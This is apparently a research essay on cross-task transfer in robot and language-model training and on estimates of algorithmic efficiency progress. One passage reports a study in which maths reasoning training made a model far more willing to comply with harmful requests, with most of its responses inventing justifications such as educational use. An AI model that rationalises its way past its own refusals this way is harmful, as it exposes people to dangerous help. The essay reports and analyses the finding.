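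A fairer comparison is with RT-2, a model of the same size and design whose robot data came only from Google's robot. On skills that were missing from that robot's data but present in the WidowX data, RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. Without the WidowX data, RT-2-X dropped to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from demonstrations of those same skills on a different robot. Data from other robots made no difference on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Web data mattered more. A smaller version of RT-2-X scored 48.7% on the new skills when it started from a web-trained model, and 0% when it was trained from scratch.

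Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) found the same dependence on data as the Python experiments. Adding data from other robots helped a humanoid most, because it had little data of its own, and the ALOHA robot least, because it already had a large dataset. *EgoX* (2026) tested 13 combinations of task and robot. Pre-training on data from people and several robots raised average progress through the tasks from 0.63 to 0.80, and the gain was larger in unfamiliar situations.

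A shared model that performs worse than specialised ones can still be a good starting point for fine-tuning. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one controller for 12 humanoid robots achieved about 85% of the reward that specialised controllers did. After fine-tuning for each robot, it achieved about 10% more than they did, and it learned much faster than a controller trained from scratch.

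But several recent studies found that pooling data made robots perform worse. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), a single model trained on five sources succeeded 10.8 percentage points less often on real robots than separate models did. Giving less weight to unhelpful examples reduced the gap to 3.3 points. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that joint training helped four-legged robots but considerably hurt two-legged ones, which had little similar data in the pool. This happened only when much of the data came from robots performing poorly. An average over all the robots could hide such a loss, as in the spillover model.

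*HEX* (2026) reports an even larger effect for a humanoid robot moving a basket from a bed to a table. The robot succeeded 53.3% of the time without pre-training, 86.7% with the best mixture of pre-training data, and 0% with only 10–20% of that data. These percentages could come from as few as 15 attempts each, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but a drop from about half to zero is unlikely to be chance.

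One cause is that the same command can make two robots move differently. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of describing movements. Pre-training on many robots raised the average score on a simulated test from 81.9% to 84.5% when they described movements relative to the robot's hand, but lowered it from 84.4% to 83.5% when they described movements relative to the room. The best model without pre-training scored 85.0%, slightly more than any pre-trained model, so on this test a good choice of coordinates helped as much as all the data from other robots. Pre-training helped more when they left the vision and language part of the model unchanged, with gains of 5.6 to 8.2 points.

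Transfer between robots also depends on the choice of training data. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that training on demonstrations matched across robots led to a success rate 22.5% higher in real-world tests than training on large open datasets. Achieving transfer therefore takes its own research, which a simple count of shared data doesn't measure.

### From mathematics to other subjects

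Language models allow experiments on more distant tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems only. One version went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. Another went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, with rewards for correct final answers. They tested both on four benchmarks of each kind:

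| Model | Mathematics (average %) | Other reasoning (average %) | Non-reasoning tasks (average %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The other reasoning tests cover science, medicine, programming and planning. The non-reasoning tests cover skills such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Both versions improved at reasoning, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the average score on the non-reasoning tests. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models.

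Much of the gain on other reasoning tasks comes from one planning benchmark, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both trained versions scored over 65%. Without that benchmark, the average rises from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% with fine-tuning. The original model's low planning score may also reflect trouble putting its answers in the required format, in which case almost any training could have helped.

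Huan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning transfers better than fine-tuning because it changes the model less. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers from another source. When asked to write a resignation email, the fine-tuned model filled its response with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are more useful for solving a maths problem.

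Later experiments cast doubt on whether this difference is inherent to the two methods. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 maths solutions with long reasoning. They also found weak transfer after one pass through the data, but after eight passes the model was better than before training at programming, science and following instructions. Scores on several tests of these skills fell before they recovered, so stopping early would have made transfer look worse than it was.

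The type of data made a large difference too:

| Training data | Competition maths (%) | Programming (%) | Science (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Number game, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Maths, short human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game contains almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on it helped with programming and science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures, such as checking its work and abandoning failing attempts. The smallest model they trained, with 1.7 billion weights, tended to copy the length of the long maths solutions but gained little or nothing from them.

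Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning gave the two methods unequal amounts of data. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each maths problem, while fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight model's average on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning the same model on as many attempts, including incorrect ones, worked about as well as reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning it on a carefully chosen mixture worked better. But 90% of that mixture came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so producing it still required reinforcement learning.

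### How far the gains reach

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much narrower transfer from reinforcement learning. They compared each of 18 published models with the model it was trained from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the training covered and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. The results varied a lot, and eight of the models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on.

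Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model separately on maths, programming, and questions that require specialised knowledge. Training on maths helped with programming, but training on maths or programming lowered scores on law, finance and medicine. The difference from Huan and colleagues' result could be due to the tests or to the model. Hu and colleagues' model was much smaller and had already learned to reason step by step, so it may have had less to gain from general practice. But they found no sign that larger models transfer better.

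Transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other, as the spillover model allows. Ren and colleagues also trained their 14-billion-weight model on programming. This raised its score on competition maths to 60.3%, a gain 89% as large as the one from training on maths. Training on maths improved programming by 60% as much as training on programming did. Hu and colleagues found stronger transfer from maths to programming, so which direction is stronger seems to depend on the model and data.

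Training on realistic programming work can also carry over to other programming work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks improved Kimi K2.7 Code, a model that already specialised in programming, on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On a benchmark with much longer tasks than those in training, the model completed five of 20 projects, up from one. The paper attributes the gains mainly to better habits for finishing work, since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

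Some apparent transfer may be training that brings out abilities a model already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved maths almost as much as training on maths problems did. Chat seems unlikely to teach that much maths. If the ability came from pre-training, the sharing between tasks happened then, and later experiments measure only how easily the ability can be put to use. Gains on open-ended tasks, however, did depend on open-ended prompts and a model to score the answers.

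### When training does harm

*Gym-V* (2026) trained models on visual puzzles and games. Training on a broad range of tasks generally improved performance on other tasks, while narrow training often reduced it. The paper traced its worst cases of negative transfer to a "default strategy" problem, in which a model learns a habit that works for the training task but is wrong for another. Transfer was weaker in games with several moves, where an early mistake affects everything after it.

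*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles often helped with maths, but that training on a single puzzle dataset often lowered programming scores. Combining two puzzle datasets made this drop smaller. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on other subjects interfered more with maths and science than with logic and puzzles.

Ren and colleagues' maths training caused harm that doesn't show up in tests of ability, making models considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests. After training, 67% of the 14-billion-weight model's responses to such requests contained attempts to justify answering, for example that the information was for education, compared with 6% before. Training on the same problems and answers without the long reasoning resulted in 31%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated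 its own refusal as one of them. If so, the increased compliance could be the same kind of transfer that made the model better at science.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

If skills transfer widely, models that are good at one task should also be good at others. Researchers have looked for this with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They give many models the same tests and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. They then look for a single hidden quantity $g$ that could explain these correlations:

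$$x_i = \lambda_i g + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on test $i$, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score depends on $g$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the score. If the tests have only $g$ in common, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$, so we can estimate the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the table of correlations. The share of the variation in scores on test $i$ that $g$ explains is $\lambda_i^2$.

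*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that a common factor explained about 66% of the variation across 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81. However, a single-factor model didn't fit the data well, and the model that did fit included a weaker second factor for some of the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a share of 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

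A strong common factor is a good reason to summarise many benchmarks in one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. It is poor evidence of transfer, because models also differ in how much compute went into them. Suppose that training on each task helps only with that task. Every score rises by 10 points when training compute increases tenfold, and the models' compute varies with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Other influences on each score are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between any two tests is then

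$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.8$$

A common factor would explain 80% of the variation, more than it did in the study of 156 models, even though there is no transfer.

Developers could produce the same pattern without using more compute. They generally know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and a well-funded company can prepare data for all of them. Its scores in maths and programming would then rise together even if training on one didn't help with the other. Analysts could remove the part of each score that compute and release date predict before looking for a common factor, but differences between companies in staff and data could still make the scores correlate. An experiment that changes only the training data avoids most of these problems.

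### From skills to research findings

Transfer experiments measure whether training a model on one task makes it better at another. Even a perfect one would not measure the productivity of research, which depends partly on whether a method developed for one task also saves effort or compute on another.

Training on one task can help with another without any new method. O'Neill and colleagues used existing network designs, and their robots still learned from each other's data. Conversely, a better network design could speed up training on both maths and law, even if a model trained on maths got no better at law.

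Two of the studies happen to contain some evidence on whether a method that works for one task or robot also works for others. Hu and colleagues took GRPO, a training method that came out of work on mathematics, and used it to train one small model separately on maths, programming and specialised knowledge. Training on maths or programming improved the model at that subject, but training on specialised knowledge made it worse at questions of that kind. Other researchers may have got better results with different data. Google DeepMind's robotics team tested a training method called Motion Transfer on several robots. It was less effective for the humanoid than for ALOHA and the two-armed Franka robot, possibly because the humanoid was so different from the others.

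## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress, on single tasks and across many

Researchers usually estimate how quickly methods improve by calculating how much less compute newer models needed to match older ones. If general-purpose research is more productive, we might expect compute requirements to fall faster on broad measures of ability than on single tasks. Published estimates of the rate are higher for broad measures, but they also cover different years and use different methods, so breadth may explain little of the difference.

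### Two ways to estimate efficiency

The more direct method is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the compute fell. If the first model used $F_0$ and another needed only $F_1$ after $T$ years, the yearly improvement is

$$g = \left(\frac{F_0}{F_1}\right)^{1/T}$$

A fall from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP in two years is an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, per year. At that rate, the compute needed halves roughly every seven months.

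Few models set an efficiency record at any given score, so a single unusual model can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to a $5^{12}$-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million times.

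The other method is to fit a scaling law with a term for time. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this for language models in 2024, with a formula that can be written as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ is its number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data and $t$ is the date in years. The other parameters are estimated from the data. The term $e^{g_N t}$ represents how better methods make a network of a given size perform like a larger one, and $e^{g_D t}$ does the same for data. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so efficiency improves by a factor of $e^{g_N + g_D}$ a year. For example, if $g_N$ is 0.3 and $g_D$ is 0.7, that factor is about 2.7.

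This method uses every model in the dataset, not just those that set records, but its estimates don't easily separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, because developers used more compute almost every year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since written that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the estimated progress from $g_D$ to $g_N$, although their sum was more stable.

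The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the fit will attribute to compute some of the gains from their methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. If developers with weaker methods compensate with more compute, the estimate will be too high. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

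### Estimates for single tasks

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered problems such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers. In these areas, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. Most of the programs were written by hand for one problem, so the report documents task-specific research, though little of that research was on neural networks.

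Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) measured how much training compute developers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won an image recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, developers could match it on ImageNet, the contest's collection of labelled photographs, with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress for some Transformers and reinforcement learning systems.

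*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two later estimates, both of which are higher. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The 2024 scaling-law study of 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023 found a halving every 8.4 months for text prediction, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. These rates are equivalent to yearly improvements of 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) for images and 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) for text.

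The text estimate is probably the most widely cited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses its range, rounded to 2–6 times a year. That range may be too narrow, since a later recalculation with updated data gave 1.5 to 64 times.

Text prediction counts as a single task because it has only one kind of score, but many of the later models in the dataset were general-purpose. A single-task measure can therefore partly reflect general-purpose research. The image estimates come closer to measuring progress in the era when each task had its own system.

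### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Single benchmarks rarely last long enough to measure a trend, so Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 1.5 should score 18%, one at 2 should score 50%, and one at 2.5 should score 82%.

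Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose GPT-3 and GPT-4 were tested on an easy benchmark, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a hard one. GPT-4's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, so we can compare GPT-3 with GPT-5. When more models share benchmarks, the comparison depends less on any one result. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

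The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the paper sets one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise of 0.55 units a year in the best models' capability is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. But the index is only as broad as its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. It also gives each benchmark its own weight, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would count the same questions twice.

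### Estimates from broad measures

To get from capability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is a model's training compute, $k$ is the effect of compute on capability, and $b$ represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated $k$ from three families of Llama models, which are Meta's open-weight language models. Within each family the training recipe is the same and only the scale differs, so any improvement should come from compute. The average $k$ was 0.168. With this value, they found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly efficiency gain is then

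$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

A year of better algorithms and data raised capability about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would have. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, which adds another $0.168 \times \ln 5 = 0.27$ units. The two gains add up to 0.57 units, close to the observed 0.55.

The estimate of 6 is fragile because $k$ is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a $k$ of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20 times. Ho and colleagues also tried several other approaches:

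| Approach | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Main method, models with the highest $b$ | 9× | 3–40× |
| $k$ estimated from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Tracking compute at a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |

They expected the estimate of 2.7 to be too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a $k$ estimated from all models includes some of the effect of better algorithms. The regression has to separate the same two trends, and they regard it mainly as a check on the other results.

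*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a different measure of capability, the time horizon estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software, so the measure is broader than a single benchmark but narrower than the ECI.

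Whitfill and colleagues found that the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power of 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes $2^{1/0.454}$, or about 4.6, times as much effective compute. If the horizon doubles every seven months, effective compute has to grow almost 14-fold a year. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 for algorithms. Using models with known training compute, they estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. Their exponent comes from only two model families.

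The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) averaged scores on ten benchmarks and tracked the least compute needed to reach averages of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or by a factor of 57 in an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data.

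Much of the difference between 16 and 57 comes from the trend at one score, 45 points. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute. Because the two results were so close together, the estimated trend at 45 points is 30,000 times a year, but this does not reflect a discovery of that size made during that week.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the ECI paper, objected that the results depended on models like Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah accepted that the objection was wrong, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied widely. Despite this disagreement, their forecasts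 for the following year were fairly close, with Scher expecting the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 20-fold and Shah about 13-fold.

Scher also distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how quickly other developers can reach an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is how far improved methods extend what the leading developers can do with the compute they have. Catch-up may be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output. The catch-up rate matters for judging who could build a dangerous model, but the frontier rate is more relevant to whether general-purpose research produces better methods.

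In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed these estimates and guessed that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

### What one index hides

An index can rise steadily while the abilities behind it improve at very different rates. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the ECI from mathematics or software engineering benchmarks alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives these scores from September 2026:

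| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra was ahead overall but three points behind in software, and its own two specialised scores were six points apart. Six points is roughly five months of progress, since the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on the general index. The pattern isn't new for Claude, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better in software than their general scores would suggest.

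These scores are relative to other models, so they show where each model is strong but not whether the whole field has advanced faster in mathematics than in software. If it has, the efficiency estimates could hide a large difference. Suppose that, with compute held fixed, capability rises by 0.4 units a year in mathematics and 0.2 in software. With $k$ at 0.168 in both, efficiency improves 11-fold a year in mathematics and 3.3-fold in software. An index that weighted them equally would show a 6-fold improvement, too low for mathematics and too high for software.

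### Do narrow benchmarks exaggerate progress?

In a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra argued that estimates of progress like Hernandez and Brown's were too high to use in the forecast. Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train a transformative system would halve about every 2.5 years instead of every 16 months, which gives a 16-fold improvement over ten years instead of about 180-fold.

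Cotra argued that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow problem with a simple, well-defined benchmark. Nobody had yet built a system that could transform the economy, so nobody could measure and reduce the compute it needed. Any efficiency gains would have to come from research on other problems. Such a system might also need several partly independent abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement. If these three each took a third of the compute, a method that halved the compute needed for one would reduce the total by only a sixth.

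Most of the broad estimates are higher than the single-task ones, which seems to contradict this. One reason could be the move to general-purpose models. When abilities share a network, a better network design can reduce the compute needed for all of them at once, and Cotra's sub-problems are less independent than they seemed. Epoch AI's Ho notes that Cotra's original median date, around 2050, may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

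But the broad estimates don't test Cotra's argument very well, because developers can work directly on many of the 38 benchmarks in the index. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported scores with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models did slightly better on the reported ones, by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress. The difference could easily have been chance.

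A constant advantage of that size wouldn't affect the estimated rate of progress, but a growing one would. If the 0.12 units had built up over two years, removing them would lower the main estimate from 6× to about 4× a year, still above Cotra's 1.3×. The test also can't detect training that helps with benchmarks in general but not with real work.

Recent trends offer some support for Cotra. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, namely the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It had not sped up on the fourth, which is based on unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML. The three that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. WeirdML gives models only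 five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that training hasn't focused on. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before the change, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years now looks too long for the abilities that benchmarks measure. It is still unclear whether progress is slower on broader, less measurable abilities. Finding out would require tracking the compute needed to do a fixed amount of varied real work, and none of these estimates does that.

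### Why the estimates are hard to compare

| Estimate | What it measures | Models from | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | About a decade from 2012 | 2.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 2019–2025 | 3.5× |
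| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6× |
| Scher | Ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× |

Further down the table, the measures get broader and the gains get larger, but the models also get newer. The larger gains could therefore reflect faster progress on every kind of task after 2023, even if narrow and broad measures did not differ in any one year.

Another difference is that the text estimate deliberately covers only pre-training, while the three broad estimates include at least some of the gains from post-training. They mostly don't count the compute used for post-training, because developers rarely publish it. Scher thinks it was less than 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models in his dataset, but much more for some, such as Grok 4. If a developer adds a lot of uncounted reinforcement learning, the model seems more efficient than it is.

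Scher credits reasoning models with their best scores but doesn't count the extra compute they use for each answer. Shah thinks training compute used to be a good proxy for cost, but that reasoning models have made it a worse one.

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, can make copying a capability take much less compute, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to reach a new one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, Google's text model, with 3% of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than 30 times if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. BERT had to be trained first, though, so someone starting from nothing would have needed 103% of BERT's compute.

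Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason, while Scher included them because followers can use existing models. This difference doesn't seem to explain why Scher's numbers are higher, since Ho and colleagues' estimate fell slightly, from 6× to 5× a year, when they put the distilled models back. However, developers often don't disclose distillation, so both versions probably included some distilled models.

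The estimates also use different kinds of score. A small fall in text-prediction error can accompany a large rise in a benchmark score, or no rise. So there is no reason to expect the compute needed to reach a fixed text-prediction error to fall at the same rate as the compute needed to reach a fixed exam score, even with the same models.

Narrow measures of recent models would give better evidence on breadth, and a few are available. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. From the relationship between compute and MMLU scores, Ho estimates that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Tadepalli takes another estimate from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, based on the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set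 of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

These numbers are closer to the older single-task estimates than to Scher's. They would fit the idea that broad measures give higher rates, but the price estimate is for running models, not training them, and both ranges overlap the ECI estimate's range. MMLU also covers dozens of subjects, so it is narrow only compared with an index.

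People who quote these estimates often ignore such differences. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year that combines the text estimate with Scher's catch-up rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources give halving times of six to eight months. This similarity does little to confirm the figures, because they are estimates of different things. One is the text estimate, another is based on the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

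### Did progress speed up when research became general?

None of these estimates clearly shows a change in the rate of progress around 2020, when much of the effort moved to general-purpose models. Most of the single-task studies fit one constant rate to the whole period. The main ECI data start in 2023, because only a few earlier models were tested on enough of the same benchmarks.

Comparing estimates from before and after the shift doesn't solve the problem, because estimates can differ even for the same task. For image recognition over overlapping years, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu found one of 9 months. A similar difference between an older image estimate and a newer language estimate may not mean that anything changed.

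The clearest acceleration came several years later. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capability of the best models over time and estimated the breakpoint from the data. They found that growth rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. Their method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulated datasets with no real change, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

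Later data strengthen the evidence for an acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. But the ECI measures capability, not efficiency, so part of the increase could come from using more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering questions, rather than from better algorithms.

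The timing also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on the shift to general-purpose research, because GPT-3 came out more than four years before the first reasoning models. The shift could still have contributed with a delay, since reasoning models are built on general-purpose ones and the new training might not have worked without them. But the speed-up is best documented in mathematics and programming, where developers worked heavily on particular kinds of task, so it could equally reflect how much task-specific research can add to a general-purpose model.

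## Ablation studies and data spending: where the efficiency gains came from

Estimates of algorithmic progress combine every change in methods and data into one number, so they can't show which kind of research produced the gains. Ablation studies test the changes one at a time. Researchers remove an innovation from a model, or swap it for the method it replaced, then retrain the model and compare its errors with those of the original.

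### Most innovations save little compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for language models. They started from a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, almost 50,000 times fewer than GPT-3 has, and measured how much more compute it needed with each older method:

| What the method does | Newer method | Older method | Compute needed with the older method |
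|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the formula that each unit applies | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Represents the order of words | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Rescales the network's internal numbers | Before each block | After each block | 1.87× |
| Sets how the rescaling works | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Changes the size of weight adjustments during training | Cosine decay | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |
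| Adjusts the weights | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.7–1.9× |

These savings overlap. Multiplying the savings in every row but the last implies that a Transformer with 2017-style components should need 3.4 times as much compute as a modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. An old component can look worse than it was because the parts around it suit its replacement, so multiplying the results of separate ablations overstates progress.

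They also used other studies to estimate an efficiency gain of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each input. All the gains combined came to less than 100-fold, but the 2024 scaling-law study of language models implies an improvement of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

The small size of the test model may explain some of the difference. A commenter in a forum thread about the paper, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, points out that the nanoGPT project made much the same changes to a model with 124 million weights and got roughly a tenfold improvement.

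### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained a modern Transformer and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) at a range of sizes. The LSTM, a common design for language before the Transformer, processes text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. It needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

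For both designs, the error $L$ falls with training compute $C$ according to

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the design. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a Transformer trained with $C_T$ has the same error as an LSTM trained with $C_L$, then

$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

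The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, since its advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. But the combined saving from the changes in the table hardly depends on scale, because a Transformer with 2017-style components has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093.

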